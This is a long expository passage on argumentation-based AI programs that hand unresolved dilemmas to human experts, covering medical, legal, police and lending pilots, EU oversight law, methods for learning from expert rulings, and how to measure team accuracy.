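1. The program says that it could not decide, names the options and shows the arguments for each.
2. The expert gives an answer and a confidence rating.
3. The program shows how similar cases turned out.
4. The expert confirms or changes the answer.

The program should complete step 3 whether or not the expert's answer matches the usual outcome. If it showed the count only when the two differed, experts would soon learn that a missing count meant their answer matched.

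People who have already made a judgment can still be swayed by bad advice. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study of a computerised diagnostic system in which clinicians abandoned their own correct decision for the system's wrong one in 6% of cases. Some of the confident judges in the COVID-19 debates did the same after hearing one adviser.

Hiding the machine's leaning from the expert may not add much accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues calculated how accurate a team could be if software combined each person's own estimate with the AI's in the best possible way. It was about as accurate as automating the cases where the AI was confident and showing people the AI's estimate on the rest. Their participants were checking facts from Wikipedia, though, and a doctor's examination could add more than their estimates did.

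*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* examines why trainee radiologists changed their first reading of a mammogram after seeing an AI's output. When they changed the classification, they sometimes said that the AI had drawn their attention to something they had missed, and about as often that they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, trust in the AI was the main reason. A count of past cases can't draw attention to anything in the image, so the changes it causes are more likely to come from trust. A clinic could ask doctors who change their answer at step 4 whether they looked at the patient's evidence again or relied on the count.

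## What has happened where such systems were put to use?

Systems that leave the decision to a person have reached different stages. In a demonstration, a program runs on examples its developers chose. In a pilot, it runs on a small scale with real patients or records. In routine use, people rely on it in their ordinary work.

| System | What it does | Who decides | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebral palsy predictor | Estimates an infant's risk from a video | Clinicians | Pilot with nine infants |
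| GAID | Lists possible gynaecological diseases | Gynaecologist | Pilot with 50 patients |
| Medica | Sets the level of access to medical records | The program, through a hospital clerk | Demonstration |
| Dutch police fraud intake | Advises people whether to file a report | The person reporting | Probably in routine use |
| Dutch police web-shop classifier | Assesses suspicious online shops | Police analyst | In development in 2020, later status unclear |
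| MATE | Recommends breast cancer treatment | Team of specialists | Routine use at one hospital by 2012 |

### A first judgment, then the machine's

*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* describes a Norwegian pilot of a model that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, a movement disorder caused by damage to the developing brain. Specialists can usually diagnose it with confidence only when a child is between one and two, although help is more effective if it starts before six months. A hospital and university in Trondheim used 557 videos of infants to develop the model, which needs only a three-minute recording. The clinic's head allowed the developers to show clinicians a prediction only after the clinicians had judged the case and decided on further treatment.

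The developers expected to have to explain how the model worked. They asked the clinicians what explanations they would need, but the clinicians couldn't say, even when shown mock-ups. The developers then showed them predictions without explanations and waited for questions. For the first infant, the prediction matched the clinicians' assessment, and nobody asked anything. For the second, the model predicted a 1% risk, but the clinicians had noticed some slightly worrying signs. One of them asked to see what the model had detected in the video.

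The developers also watched three clinicians settle a disagreement about an infant. One had noticed signs of cerebral palsy and, with little explanation, replayed a ten-second clip until the other two saw them too. This gave the developers the idea for a graph that shows the model's predicted risk for every five seconds of video, so that clinicians can replay the parts where it is high.

The clinicians used the graph this way for the third infant, whose overall risk the model estimated at 8%. They replayed the last 30 seconds, when the estimate rose, and noticed a clenched fist. They explained that a clenched fist without other signs is usually a coincidence.

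The model's estimate and the clinicians' judgement differed seriously only for the eighth infant. The model put the risk of cerebral palsy at 76%, while the clinicians had judged it to be low. One clinician wondered what she had missed, so she watched the video again and assessed the infant's movements further, and the infant did poorly. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but they decided to monitor the child more closely.

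The graph points the clinicians to something they can examine but does not include reasons for its estimates. The clinicians supply the arguments themselves, such as the clenched fist and the reason to discount it. The endometrial program might help a gynaecologist more if it marked the part of the image each argument is based on instead of reporting texture measurements.

With nine infants and three clinicians, the pilot was too small to show whether decisions improved. About nine in ten children in the screening programme do not have the condition, so the group may have contained only one who did. The extra attention to the eighth infant could have caught the condition early or been a false alarm. The graph is also more useful for checking high-risk ratings than low-risk ones, because if the model misses a sign and rates the whole video as low risk, the graph gives clinicians no moment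 to replay.

### GAID's list of suspected diseases

GAID, the gynaecology assistant that runs on Gorgias, is the closest of these systems to Kakas and Michael's proposal. Kakas also helped to develop GAID. A doctor enters the patient's symptoms, history and test results, and GAID lists the suspected diseases out of the 137 it covers. According to Spanoudakis and colleagues, clicking on a disease shows the reasons for suspecting it and the reasons for or against preferring it to the others. The explanation can also include a fact to check, such as whether the patient has had the HPV vaccine.

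Tanos, Yiangou and colleagues (2024), in *Gynaecological Artificial Intelligence Diagnostics (GAID) GAID and Its Performance as a Tool*, tested the system. Its arguments come from diagnostic tables that a junior doctor helped to draft from guidelines and medical literature, and a senior doctor then corrected and approved. Each row of a table adds detail to the one above, and arguments from a lower row outrank those from higher rows. The bean program's preference for more specific arguments works in much the same way. One table deals with sexually transmitted and related infections:

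| What the doctor has entered | Infections GAID still suspects |
|---|---|
| Vaginal discharge | Bacterial vaginosis, trichomoniasis, gonorrhoea, thrush, chlamydia |
| The discharge is also profuse, thin and green | Bacterial vaginosis, trichomoniasis, gonorrhoea |
| It is also frothy | Bacterial vaginosis, trichomoniasis |

The last row leaves a dilemma between two infections. A laboratory test can usually tell them apart, so the doctor does not have to choose by weighing the reasons for each.

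The test involved 50 patients and one doctor. The researchers ran each patient's record through GAID in stages, starting with the main symptoms and ending with the results of examinations and laboratory tests. The doctor then checked GAID's list for missing diseases and ones that did not belong. GAID's average score for closeness to the specialist's diagnoses was 0.853.

Longer lists of diseases seem to score higher on this measure, so GAID's score does not mean that it diagnosed 85% of the patients correctly. In the draft that the journal's reviewers read, the specialist scored 0.246, and one reviewer asked whether specialists really miss the diagnosis in 70% of cases. Tanos and colleagues replied that they do not. GAID considers a wider range of diseases, while a specialist usually starts with the common ones.

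The same reviewer objected that a specialist consultation should produce an accurate diagnosis, not a large number of possibilities. Tanos and colleagues answered that a broad first look helps doctors avoid overdiagnosing common conditions and overlooking rare ones. The aim is reasonable, but a list of all 137 diseases would also include the rare ones without narrowing the diagnosis. To judge whether GAID's lists are useful, a clinic would need to know how long they are and how often they contain the right disease, as it would for a prediction set.

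Tanos and colleagues accept that 50 patients are too few to validate the system, and say that sensitivity and specificity were beyond the scope of their study. They hope to measure the effects on patients and on doctors' workload in a larger study. Their test compared GAID's output with the doctor's, so it does not show whether doctors diagnose better with GAID than without it.

### Medica's articles of law

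Medica is the Gorgias program that applies the law on access to medical records. It distinguishes six levels of access, from full to none, and eight kinds of requester, including the patient, relatives, the family doctor and third parties. The decision also depends on the purpose of the request and on circumstances such as whether the patient has consented or died.

Spanoudakis and colleagues describe a doctor who requests a patient's blood test in order to treat the patient. The hospital clerk who handles the request sees a plain-language explanation of what to do and another that cites the relevant article and paragraph of the law.

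When a requester asks how to get more access, Medica runs a second version of its rules that can assume facts that nobody has established, such as the patient's consent. If an assumption would raise the level of access, Medica shows the requester what they would need to confirm.

People supply Medica with facts but do not choose between conflicting arguments, because the legislation sets the priorities. That suits a clerk, who has no authority to decide which article should prevail. If two articles really did conflict, the case should go to a lawyer. Spanoudakis and colleagues present Medica as a worked example and report no trial in a hospital.

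### Fraud reports and suspicious web shops

The Dutch police receive thousands of complaints about online trade fraud every year, some of them from buyers whose parcel is only late. *Argumentation-driven information extraction for online crime reports* (Schraagen, Testerink and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that extracts facts from a person's written account, builds arguments from them and asks further questions when it needs to. Daphne Odekerken, whose method for finding relevant facts appeared earlier, helped develop the system.

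In slides about the police's AI laboratory, Bex (2023) gives a fictitious example of such a report. A buyer pays for a bicycle on eBay and never receives it. The seller had said he lived far away, but the buyer has since seen on Facebook that he lives nearby. The program applies rules, with exceptions, from Dutch criminal law and police policy. It concludes that this is not fraud, because the buyer has waited less than five days, and recommends not filing an official report yet.

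This reply gives the buyer a clear reason and an obvious next step, which is to wait. But it leaves out the seller's false statement about where he lives, which is an argument for fraud. A police analyst judging the case would also need to see that.

Police analysts also check suspicious online shops by hand. *Towards Transparent Human-in-the-Loop Classification of Fraudulent Web Shops* (Odekerken and Bex, 2020) describes a program designed for this work that combines arguments with comparisons to other cases. It classifies a shop and can explain the result in more or less detail. It also suggests possible corrections to the facts behind its decision, and the analyst can add other facts.

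The suggestions direct the analyst to the weak points of the program's case, which should help them catch some of its definite errors. But the analyst starts from the program's classification, so they may still rely on it too much.

*AI-assisted message processing for the Netherlands National Police* (Testerink, Odekerken and Bex, 2019) demonstrates a prototype from a third project, which helps staff process the growing number of messages that the police receive from citizens and international partners.

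Evidence about which systems are now in use is incomplete. Borg and Bex (2021), in *Explaining Arguments at the Dutch National Police*, state that several argument-based applications were in use, with analysts and citizens as possible users. The Dutch government's algorithm register describes a Smart Choice Tool, which the police have built into their online forms for reporting crime. Its developers used reports of online trade fraud, so it may well be a version of the intake system, though this similarity is not proof.

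A staff profile on Utrecht University's *Data-driven police work* page, which lists publications from 2023, describes Odekerken as still implementing the intake system. Members of the public probably use some version of it while development continues. It is unclear whether analysts ever used the web-shop classifier in their daily work.

The register records one check on the Smart Choice Tool. The police asked TNO, a Dutch research organisation, to study whether people could understand and use it, and followed TNO's recommendations on language and design. A tool that is easy to use could still wrongly discourage someone from reporting a real fraud, so a fuller test would follow up the people it advised not to file a report.

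### Cancer team meetings

Shaheen and colleagues based their rules for expert discussions on cancer team meetings, where surgeons, oncologists, pathologists and other specialists agree on each patient's treatment. They cite MATE, a program that Patkar, Acosta and colleagues developed to support such meetings and described in *Using computerised decision support to improve compliance of cancer multidisciplinary meetings* (2012).

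*Cancer Multidisciplinary Team Meetings* describes the program while it was still on trial at the Royal Free Hospital in London. Systems of this type check a patient's data, including other illnesses, against guidelines during the meeting. They suggest treatments and link each one to the evidence for it.

An earlier experiment had shown that such software can keep doctors closer to guidelines. Patkar, Hurt and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence-based guidelines and decision support services*, asked 24 breast clinicians to work both with and without a web-based program. They departed from the guidelines 60 times without it and 16 times with it.

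The 2012 evaluation compared MATE's recommendations with the team's decisions in a sample of 984. MATE's recommendations followed the guidelines 97% of the time and the team's decisions 93.2%, a difference of about 37 decisions. MATE also identified 61% more patients who might be eligible for clinical trials. By then, the hospital was using the program routinely in its breast cancer meetings.

The result about clinical trials is more persuasive, because a busy team can easily forget to check every patient against the entry criteria. Agreement with guidelines is an easy test for a program that works from guidelines. Some of the team's departures from the guidelines may have been sensible, for example if a patient was too frail for the recommended chemotherapy. The evaluation did not measure the effect on patients' health, but it recommended further studies that would.

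MATE advises the team but does not choose which patients it should discuss, and that choice is becoming more important. According to *Pros and cons of streamlining and use of computerised clinical decision support* (Walraven, Verhoeven and colleagues, 2023), specialist teams now discuss nearly every patient with cancer, and the growth in numbers is unsustainable. In the United Kingdom, teams spend two minutes or less on around half of their patients.

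*Augmentation of a multidisciplinary team meeting with a clinical decision support system* tested a way to reduce the load at Guy's Cancer Centre in London. The researchers took 213 past cases of breast cancer and compared the treatments suggested by Watson for Oncology, an IBM program, with those chosen by a panel of four consultants. They then built a decision tree to pick out cases in which the program was likely to agree with the panel. For the general treatment plan, the tree leaves a patient to the program if any of these conditions holds:

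- The cancer is at stage 1.
- The cancer is at stage 2 or 3, the patient is under 50, and the tumour is HER2-positive (it has high levels of a protein that promotes growth).
- The cancer is at stage 2 or 3, the patient is under 50, and the tumour has neither high HER2 nor oestrogen receptors.

Everyone else goes to the team. The published percentages correspond to roughly these numbers:

| | Program agrees with panel | Program disagrees with panel |
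|---|---|---|
| Left to the program | 86 | 0 |
| Sent to the team | 111 | 16 |

The tree would have spared the team about 40% of its cases, and in all of those the program's recommendation would have matched the panel's. The researchers intended the tree to refer too many patients rather than too few, because they considered a wrong treatment worse than an unnecessary discussion. The recommendations would also have matched for 111 of the 127 patients the tree sent to the team.

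Some errors would probably occur with new patients. The researchers measured the tree's performance on random halves of the same records used to build it. Even on fresh records, 86 cases without an error would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 4%. The panel had also seen the program's suggestions before agreeing on the right answers, which may have biased it towards them. The researchers counted some of the program's American treatments as correct because they expected the program could be adapted to British practice. They say that hospitals should adapt the program and test it on new patients before using it routinely.

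When a meeting discusses fewer patients, its members also have fewer chances to learn from one another, which these figures do not measure. Shaheen and colleagues reviewed 14 articles on communication among medical experts, mostly about cancer meetings, and found that 12 mentioned the transfer of knowledge between specialists. If only the hard cases remain, trainees will hear fewer discussions of ordinary ones.

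*OCTOPUS* (Ouattassi, Azdad and colleagues, 2023) describes a program developed in Morocco for head and neck cancers. It applies guidelines to the details a patient's doctor enters and produces a decision, which the members of the team must approve. If they disagree or the case is complex, the program proposes a meeting in person. Using the doctors' disagreement in this way could catch an error that nothing in the program would flag, provided that at least one doctor examines the case properly before deciding whether to approve. The published study is preliminary.

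### What European law asks of the person

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Spanoudakis and colleagues argue that people can't meaningfully contest a decision without an explanation they understand.

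These rules matter most for the cases a program does not hand over. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the expert decides 200 dilemmas and the program decides the other 800. If the decisions significantly affect people, each of those 800 needs its own meaningful human involvement or must fall under an exception, regardless of the expert's work on the dilemmas.

Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, a reviewer's signature is not enough. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held in the SCHUFA case that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. By analogy, a program's leaning could count as the decision if experts almost always follow it.

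The GDPR does not cover police work on criminal offences. Article 11 of a separate directive on law enforcement restricts solely automated decisions in that work.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act adds requirements for the design of high-risk systems. The people who oversee such a system must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
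- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse its output, or decide not to use it
- interrupt it safely.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, which include some police work, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime.

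A clerk who sees only a recommendation and cannot change it would satisfy neither law. A consultant with full authority could also fail to satisfy them if she approved the program's answer without looking at the patient's records. Presenting a dilemma without a recommendation makes such approval harder, because the consultant has to choose an option. She could still pick the first one on the list every time, and with two minutes per patient she might have little time to do better.

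## What can the system learn from the expert's decision?

If the program stores nothing from an expert's decision, it will hand over the next case that has the same conflicting arguments. It can store the decision as a label (the answer alone), a reason, or a priority argument, and the choice affects how it handles later cases.

### One ruling on a loan

Suppose a lender's program holds two arguments with no priority between them:

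- Record: the applicant has repaid earlier loans on time, so grant the loan.
- Income: the applicant's income is irregular, so refuse it.

Both apply to a self-employed plumber. The program hands the case to a loan officer, who grants the loan because the plumber's savings would cover six months of repayments.

Suppose both arguments apply to 100 later applicants. Forty have similar savings, and the officer would grant loans to 38 of them but to only 15 of the other 60.

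| What the program stores | Settled as the officer would | Settled differently | Still handed over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label: grant the plumber's loan | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Reason: savings cover six months, so grant | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Conditional priority: with such savings, record outranks income | 38 | 2 | 60 |
| Unconditional priority: record outranks income | 53 | 47 | 0 |

The label resolves only the plumber's case. The reason gives the program a second argument for granting, but the program still can't rank it against the income argument. If the program ranked the new argument above every argument for refusal, it would also grant loans to people with savings who had defaulted before. The conditional priority is safer because it applies only when both original arguments apply.

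With the unconditional priority, the program resolves every dilemma but gets nearly half of the cases wrong by the officer's standard. It no longer sends her the cases it gets wrong, because it now reaches a definite conclusion in each of them.

### Where to look for more data

The officer identified savings as the fact that mattered. A program can also search for such facts itself, as ArgEML does when it reduces dilemmas. Kakas and Michael suggest that a learner faced with the small wrinkled bean should look for conditions under which the argument from size is stronger than the argument from texture, or the reverse. More examples of large smooth beans would not help the learner find those conditions.

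In the loan example, the lender would look up past applicants with a good record and an irregular income, then check how those who repaid differ from those who didn't. If the records don't include savings, this search can't find the officer's condition, so it is worth asking her.

### Explaining the cases a learner gets wrong

In argument-based machine learning, experts explain selected examples. *Argument Based Machine Learning Applied to Law* (Možina, Žabkar and colleagues, 2006) illustrates this with three credit applications. A manager approves Mrs Brown, who is rich, and Miss White, who pays regularly, but refuses Mr Grey, who is neither rich nor a regular payer. Both women are blond, so a learning algorithm could fit all three decisions with the rule "if the applicant is blond, approve".

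The expert then adds that Mrs Brown got credit because she is rich. The learner now needs at least one rule that covers her and includes wealth as a condition. The blond rule no longer accounts for her approval, but "if rich, approve" does. The expert only has to give a reason that applies to Mrs Brown, which is easier than stating a general lending policy.

Experts can't explain every example, so the method chooses which ones to ask about. Možina, Guid and colleagues, in *Fighting Knowledge Acquisition Bottleneck with Argument Based Machine Learning*, describe the procedure:

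1. Learn rules from examples with known answers.
2. Test the rules repeatedly on examples held back from learning, and pick the example with the largest average error.
3. Ask the expert why this example has the answer it does. If the reason mentions something the data do not record, add it as a new feature.
4. Learn again with the reason attached. Look for a counter-example, which is an example with the opposite answer that the new reason makes the rules more likely to get wrong.
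5. Ask the expert what distinguishes the two examples, add the answer to the reason, and repeat step 4 until no counter-example remains. Then return to step 1.

One test of the method used the chess concept of a "bad bishop", a bishop whose own pawns get in its way. Two strong players judged the bishops in 200 positions, half for learning and half for testing. The first position the method selected had a bishop that was not bad, and the players explained that pawns did not seriously restrict its movement. The method then found a bishop that could also move freely but that the players had judged bad. They pointed out that this one had more pawns on squares of its own colour, some of them in the centre, and the method added that condition to the reason.

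Step 5 guards against rulings that are too broad. In the loan example, the system could find a refused applicant with a good record and an irregular income, and prompt the officer to explain how that applicant differs from the plumber.

With seven explanations and five new features, accuracy on the test positions rose from 72% to 95%. Other learning methods given the new features but no explanations also improved, but by less, so the features account for part of the gain. The two players, who co-wrote the paper, had also judged the test positions, so the 95% measures agreement with them.

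In the legal study, explanations raised accuracy only slightly but improved the rules considerably. The study used 2,400 fictional claims for a benefit paid to pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. Without explanations, the learner was right on 99% of test cases, but one of its six rules wrongly refused everyone over 89, and it had missed the rules about distance from the hospital. Explanations of seven cases removed the false rule, added approximate versions of the distance rules and raised accuracy to 99.8%.

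Some real decisions used for learning will be wrong. To simulate this, the researchers replaced a share of the learning labels with random ones but left the explained cases correct. When they replaced 20% of the labels, accuracy was 92.0% with explanations and 88.7% without. About half of the random labels would have matched the originals, so only around 10% of all the learning labels were wrong. Error rates in real records can be much higher. Možina and colleagues cite a British parliamentary committee that found a 50% error rate in first decisions on a disability benefit.

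The explanations can also be wrong. In his doctoral dissertation, Možina reports that false explanations did not lower the quality of the learned rules, although he had too few experiments with experts for a valid statistical test. The method probably limits the harm by checking each explanation against many other labelled examples, whereas a priority copied from one officer's ruling is not checked this way.

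### Machine coaching

In argument-based machine learning the expert explains a known answer, while in machine coaching a person first sees the program's reasons and then objects to them. *Machine Coaching* (Loizos Michael, 2019) gives the example of a phone assistant that silences a call during a work meeting. The user asks why, and the assistant lists the facts and rules it used. The user replies that the assistant may interrupt when their spouse calls. The assistant adds this as a rule and ranks it above the conflicting rules about meetings and calls at night.

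In this case, one objection teaches the assistant as much as many observations would. If it learned only from which calls the user answered, it would need several examples and could still draw the wrong conclusion. For instance, if only the spouse called at night, it might drop the rule against interruptions at night altogether.

The formal procedure repeats the following steps:

1. The program receives a case and presents the rules that support its conclusions.
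2. The coach can object that a rule is unfamiliar, that it contributes nothing, that a relevant rule is missing, or that the program has no defence against a counterargument.
3. The program deletes unfamiliar or useless rules. It adds missing rules and counterarguments, and ranks them above any existing rules they conflict with.
4. The program stops when the coach has accepted its reasons in enough consecutive cases.

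Michael proves that this works efficiently if the coach follows the procedure and the coach's rules can be ranked in a single order of priority. For any chosen ε and δ, the program has at least a 1 − δ chance of finishing with rules that the coach would object to in at most a fraction ε of new cases. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, there is at least a 99% chance that the coach would object in no more than 5% of new cases. The time required grows polynomially, rather than exponentially, with 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the cases and the coach's rules.

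The theorem guarantees that the program will agree with its coach. That is the right aim for a phone assistant or the household's shopping policy, where the correct choice is the one the user prefers. But a program coached by a doctor with a mistaken belief about cancer would learn the mistake. Michael does not assume that advice is infallible, and he expects coaching to suit everyday tasks where errors have no critical consequences.

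Markos, Thoma and Michael (2022), in *Machine Coaching with Proxy Coaches*, tested the method with algorithms as coaches. They invented 132 policies, each a set of ranked rules over 20 yes-or-no facts. The coaches saw only labelled cases and had to work out useful advice from them. The results on new cases were:

| Source of the advice | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, narrow advice | 93% | about 3% | 4% |
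| Decision tree, broader advice | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| Random forest | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Trial and error | 80% | 19% | 1% |

The first two rows show the same trade-off as the loan priorities. Broader advice left fewer cases unanswered but produced more errors, most of which later advice corrected. About 10 to 20 pieces of advice were enough for the system to perform fairly well.

Human coaches may be less consistent than algorithms. Markos and colleagues used algorithms as coaches partly because people tire, and because nobody can inspect the policy in a person's head to check whether the program has learned it. Studies with people are also scarce outside coaching. In *Argumentation and Machine Learning*, Rago, Čyras and colleagues (2024) review work combining the two fields and call the lack of user studies a crucial gap.

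### Past rulings as precedents

A program can also keep whole cases and treat each one as an argument for deciding similar cases the same way. Kakas and Michael describe a method in which the more specific precedent wins, as the more specific argument does in the bean program.

Precedents can also conflict. Suppose the officer grants the plumber's loan and later refuses a baker who also has a good record and an irregular income but owes money to another lender. The next applicant has a good record, an irregular income, savings and a debt to another lender. Both precedents apply and neither is more specific, so the program has a new dilemma. The officer can at least see her earlier decisions, which may help her be consistent.

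In *Learning and Joint Deliberation through Argumentation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ontañón and Plaza use past examples to learn which of two arguments to prefer. This method could break a tie between the arguments for each option if the program had enough similar cases.

A precedent without a reason is hard to apply because it doesn't show which facts mattered. The file lists the plumber's trade and hometown along with the savings, and a program that required all of them to match would rarely find a precedent. Legal decisions usually come with at least a brief justification, which Možina and colleagues suggest using as the explanation for a case. Their method could then pick out the justifications worth reading from several thousand.

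### Checking a ruling before learning from it

Suppose an expert is right on 75% of dilemmas, and the same answer is right whenever a particular pair of arguments clashes. If the system learns from one ruling which argument takes priority, it has a 25% chance of getting the order wrong. Waiting for five rulings and following the majority would reduce this to about 10% if the mistakes are independent, but would help little if one expert made all five rulings under the same misconception.

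The program could also question the ruling. *Acquiring knowledge from expert agents in a structured argumentation setting* describes a client program that consults an expert program about buying shares in a company, Acme. The expert recommends buying because Acme has a new product. The client has a contrary argument, that Acme is merging with another company and mergers are risky. It sends this argument to the expert, which replies that the other company is strong. The client can then accept the advice and still keep its information about mergers.

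A lender's program could likewise ask the officer why the plumber's irregular income did not matter. If she has no answer, her ruling can still stand in the plumber's case, but the program should not turn it into a priority.

The basic client program always agrees with the expert in the end, though an extension lets it reject the expert's opinion. Agreement is a poor test of learning. In the simulations for *Interactive Explanations by Conflict Resolution via Argumentative Exchanges* (2023), a machine that gave the greatest possible weight to everything it learned reached agreement more often but persuaded the other side less often. If such a machine had the better argument, agreeing would make its conclusions worse.

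### What the handed-over cases leave out

Rulings on dilemmas also come from an unrepresentative group of cases. The lender's program refuses applicants with an irregular income and no good repayment record, so the officer never sees them. The applicants with an irregular income who reach her have all repaid earlier loans on time, and she approves 53 of 100. A system that learns only from her rulings could conclude that an irregular income hardly matters, then start lending to people with no record of repayment.

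Storing conditional priorities limits this problem because it leaves the program's other conclusions unchanged, but it can't correct mistakes in those conclusions. To correct them, the officer also needs to see some ordinary cases, which argument-based machine learning would select if their correct answers were known. Michael's guarantee has the same limit because it covers only new cases drawn from the same source as the coached ones. Loan outcomes don't fully solve the problem either, because they don't show whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

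Even a broad sample can lack the cases that would reveal a rule. In the fictional benefit scheme, men qualified at 65 and women at 60. Every man between those ages in the data also failed another condition, so the learner could predict their outcomes correctly without using sex as a factor.

### When experts disagree

Experts often apply the same policy differently. Možina and colleagues cite US disability insurance figures for 2000, when 65% of applicants in New Hampshire received an award, compared with 31% in Texas. The applicants may have differed, but a system that learned from one state's rulings could acquire priorities that officials in the other state would reject.

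Machine coaching handles disagreement between experts badly. The program ranks each new rule above the older rules it conflicts with, so if two loan officers took turns as coach and disagreed, it would follow whichever rule was added last. The theorem doesn't apply to them, because their combined rules have no single order of priority. A program coached from scratch in this way never has two conflicting rules of equal rank, so the officers could not teach it that a case is a dilemma.

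A better approach is to ask both officers, as in step 5, what distinguishes the loan they would grant from the one their colleague would refuse. If they name a fact, such as savings, the program can add a conditional priority. If they agree on the facts but one is more willing to risk a default, the lender's management should decide how much risk to accept.

Sometimes the experts can't state the difference in terms the program can use. The chess players said that one bishop and the queen together threatened the opposing king, so the bishop was not bad. This was a good reason in that position, but turning it into features would have been impractical, so the method moved on to another example.

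The disagreement should remain a dilemma if the experts have the same facts, neither can answer the other's argument, and nobody with the authority to set a priority has done so. The program can store both rulings with their reasons and show them to the next officer who receives such a case. If repayment records later favour one side, the lender can add a priority.

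## How can one tell whether the arrangement works?

The obvious measure is team accuracy. In the endometrial test, the program reached a correct, definite conclusion on 71% of images and left 11% as dilemmas, so

team accuracy = 71% + 11% × the expert's accuracy on the dilemmas.

With a perfect expert, team accuracy is 82%, because the expert never sees the cases where the machine gives a definite but wrong answer. Tossing a coin for each dilemma gives 76.5%, only 5.5 percentage points less. If the expert's accuracy on the dilemmas improves from 65% to 75%, team accuracy rises by only 1.1 points, which a clinic could easily miss if it watched only the total. The clinic should also report the expert's accuracy on the dilemmas alone.

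Only five of the 45 test images were dilemmas. Even if an expert had decided them, the result would have shown little:

| Dilemmas the expert gets right | 95% interval for the expert's true accuracy | Chance that a coin does at least as well |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 48% to 100% | 3% |
| 4 of 5 | 28% to 99% | 19% |
| 3 of 5 | 15% to 95% | 50% |

A coin flip is also easy to beat. If the program's best guess is right 70% of the time, it will get all five dilemmas right in about one test out of six. To have an 80% chance of showing that an expert who is right 75% of the time beats a coin flip, a clinic needs about 30 dilemmas, or 270 images at the same dilemma rate. Showing that the same expert beats the program's best guess takes about 640 dilemmas, or nearly 6,000 images.

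### Partial credit for a dilemma

An automated learner needs a score before any expert has decided anything. The version of ArgEML that Prentzas tested in 2023 uses a "learning assessment", which gives each dilemma a fixed weight:

learning assessment = (correct definite conclusions + weight × dilemmas) / all cases

The suggested weight for problems with two possible answers is one half. The weight replaces the expert's accuracy in the team accuracy formula, so a weight of one half assumes that the expert will do no better than chance.

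The assumption matters because the score guides the learning. A group of 20 dilemmas, 14 of them benign, earns 10 points if left as dilemmas and 14 if a new priority argument makes "benign" the definite answer, so adding the argument raises the score. But the team does better leaving the dilemmas to a gynaecologist if she would get 15 of the 20 right, and better with the priority argument if she would get only 12 right. With a weight of one half, the score is the same in both cases, and forcing an answer can raise it in any group that is not evenly split.

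Developers should therefore measure the weight by having experts decide a sample of dilemmas, using the same display they will use in practice. The weight may differ between groups of dilemmas. It can also change as learning proceeds, because the learner tends to resolve the easier dilemmas first and leave the harder ones for the expert.

The 2023 test on the ACSRS records shows how much the program's score depends on the weight given to dilemmas. On the 40 test cases, the program's learning assessment was 0.71, against 0.78 for the random forest. If each dilemma counts as half a correct conclusion, only one set of whole numbers fits the published figures: 24 correct conclusions, 7 wrong ones and 9 dilemmas. The random forest was right on 31 cases. The program and an expert together would match that if the expert got 7 of the 9 dilemmas right, and would be two cases ahead if the expert got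 all 9 right.

The argument-based program's definite accuracy fell from 0.94 on the training data to 0.77 on new cases, a larger drop than the random forest's fall in accuracy from 0.90 to 0.78. This suggests that some of the learned exceptions and priorities fitted chance patterns in the training records, though 40 cases are too few to be sure.

Readers who compare this study with the endometrial one need to be careful, because the two papers define "definite accuracy" differently. In 2022 it meant correct definite conclusions divided by all cases. In 2023 it meant the same number divided by definite conclusions only. Here are both studies on both definitions:

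| | Endometrial test | ACSRS test |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 45 | 40 |
| Definite and correct | 32 | 24 |
| Definite and wrong | 8 | 7 |
| Dilemmas | 5 | 9 |
| Definite accuracy, 2022 definition | 71% | 60% |
| Definite accuracy, 2023 definition | 80% | 77% |
| Learning assessment, weight of one half | 77% | 71% |
| Team accuracy with a perfect expert | 82% | 83% |

The program did worse on ACSRS under both definitions, although comparing the published figures of 71% and 77% would suggest that it did better. Under the 2023 definition, a program can also raise its score by leaving hard cases as dilemmas. A program that reached one correct definite conclusion and left everything else to the expert would score 100%.

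### Four conditions to compare

Team accuracy doesn't show where the accuracy came from. A trial needs at least four conditions, in which the same kinds of cases go to:

1. the machine alone, which makes its best guess on dilemmas
2. the expert alone, who decides every case
3. the machine, with dilemmas handed to the expert without arguments
4. the machine, with dilemmas handed to the expert with the arguments for each option.

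Suppose a trial with 1,000 cases, 200 of them dilemmas, had these invented results:

| Condition | Ordinary cases right (of 800) | Dilemmas right (of 200) | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 760 | 140 | 90.0% |
| Expert alone | 730 | 138 | 86.8% |
| Hand-over without arguments | 760 | 142 | 90.2% |
| Hand-over with arguments | 760 | 150 | 91.0% |

A hospital that compared the new system only with its old practice, the expert alone, would see a gain of 4.2 points. Three of those points come from ordinary cases, where the program is more accurate than the expert. The arguments account for 0.8 points, or eight extra dilemmas out of 200. Without the third condition, the hospital couldn't judge whether that gain is worth the time spent reading the arguments.

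In the condition without arguments, the expert should still see a notice that the program could not decide, along with the options. Otherwise the trial would mix up the effect of the arguments with that of the notice, which seemed to help by itself in the experiment with wildlife photographs. The trial should also randomly select which dilemmas come with arguments. If doctors could choose, they might open the arguments only for the cases they found hardest, and the arguments would then appear to do harm.

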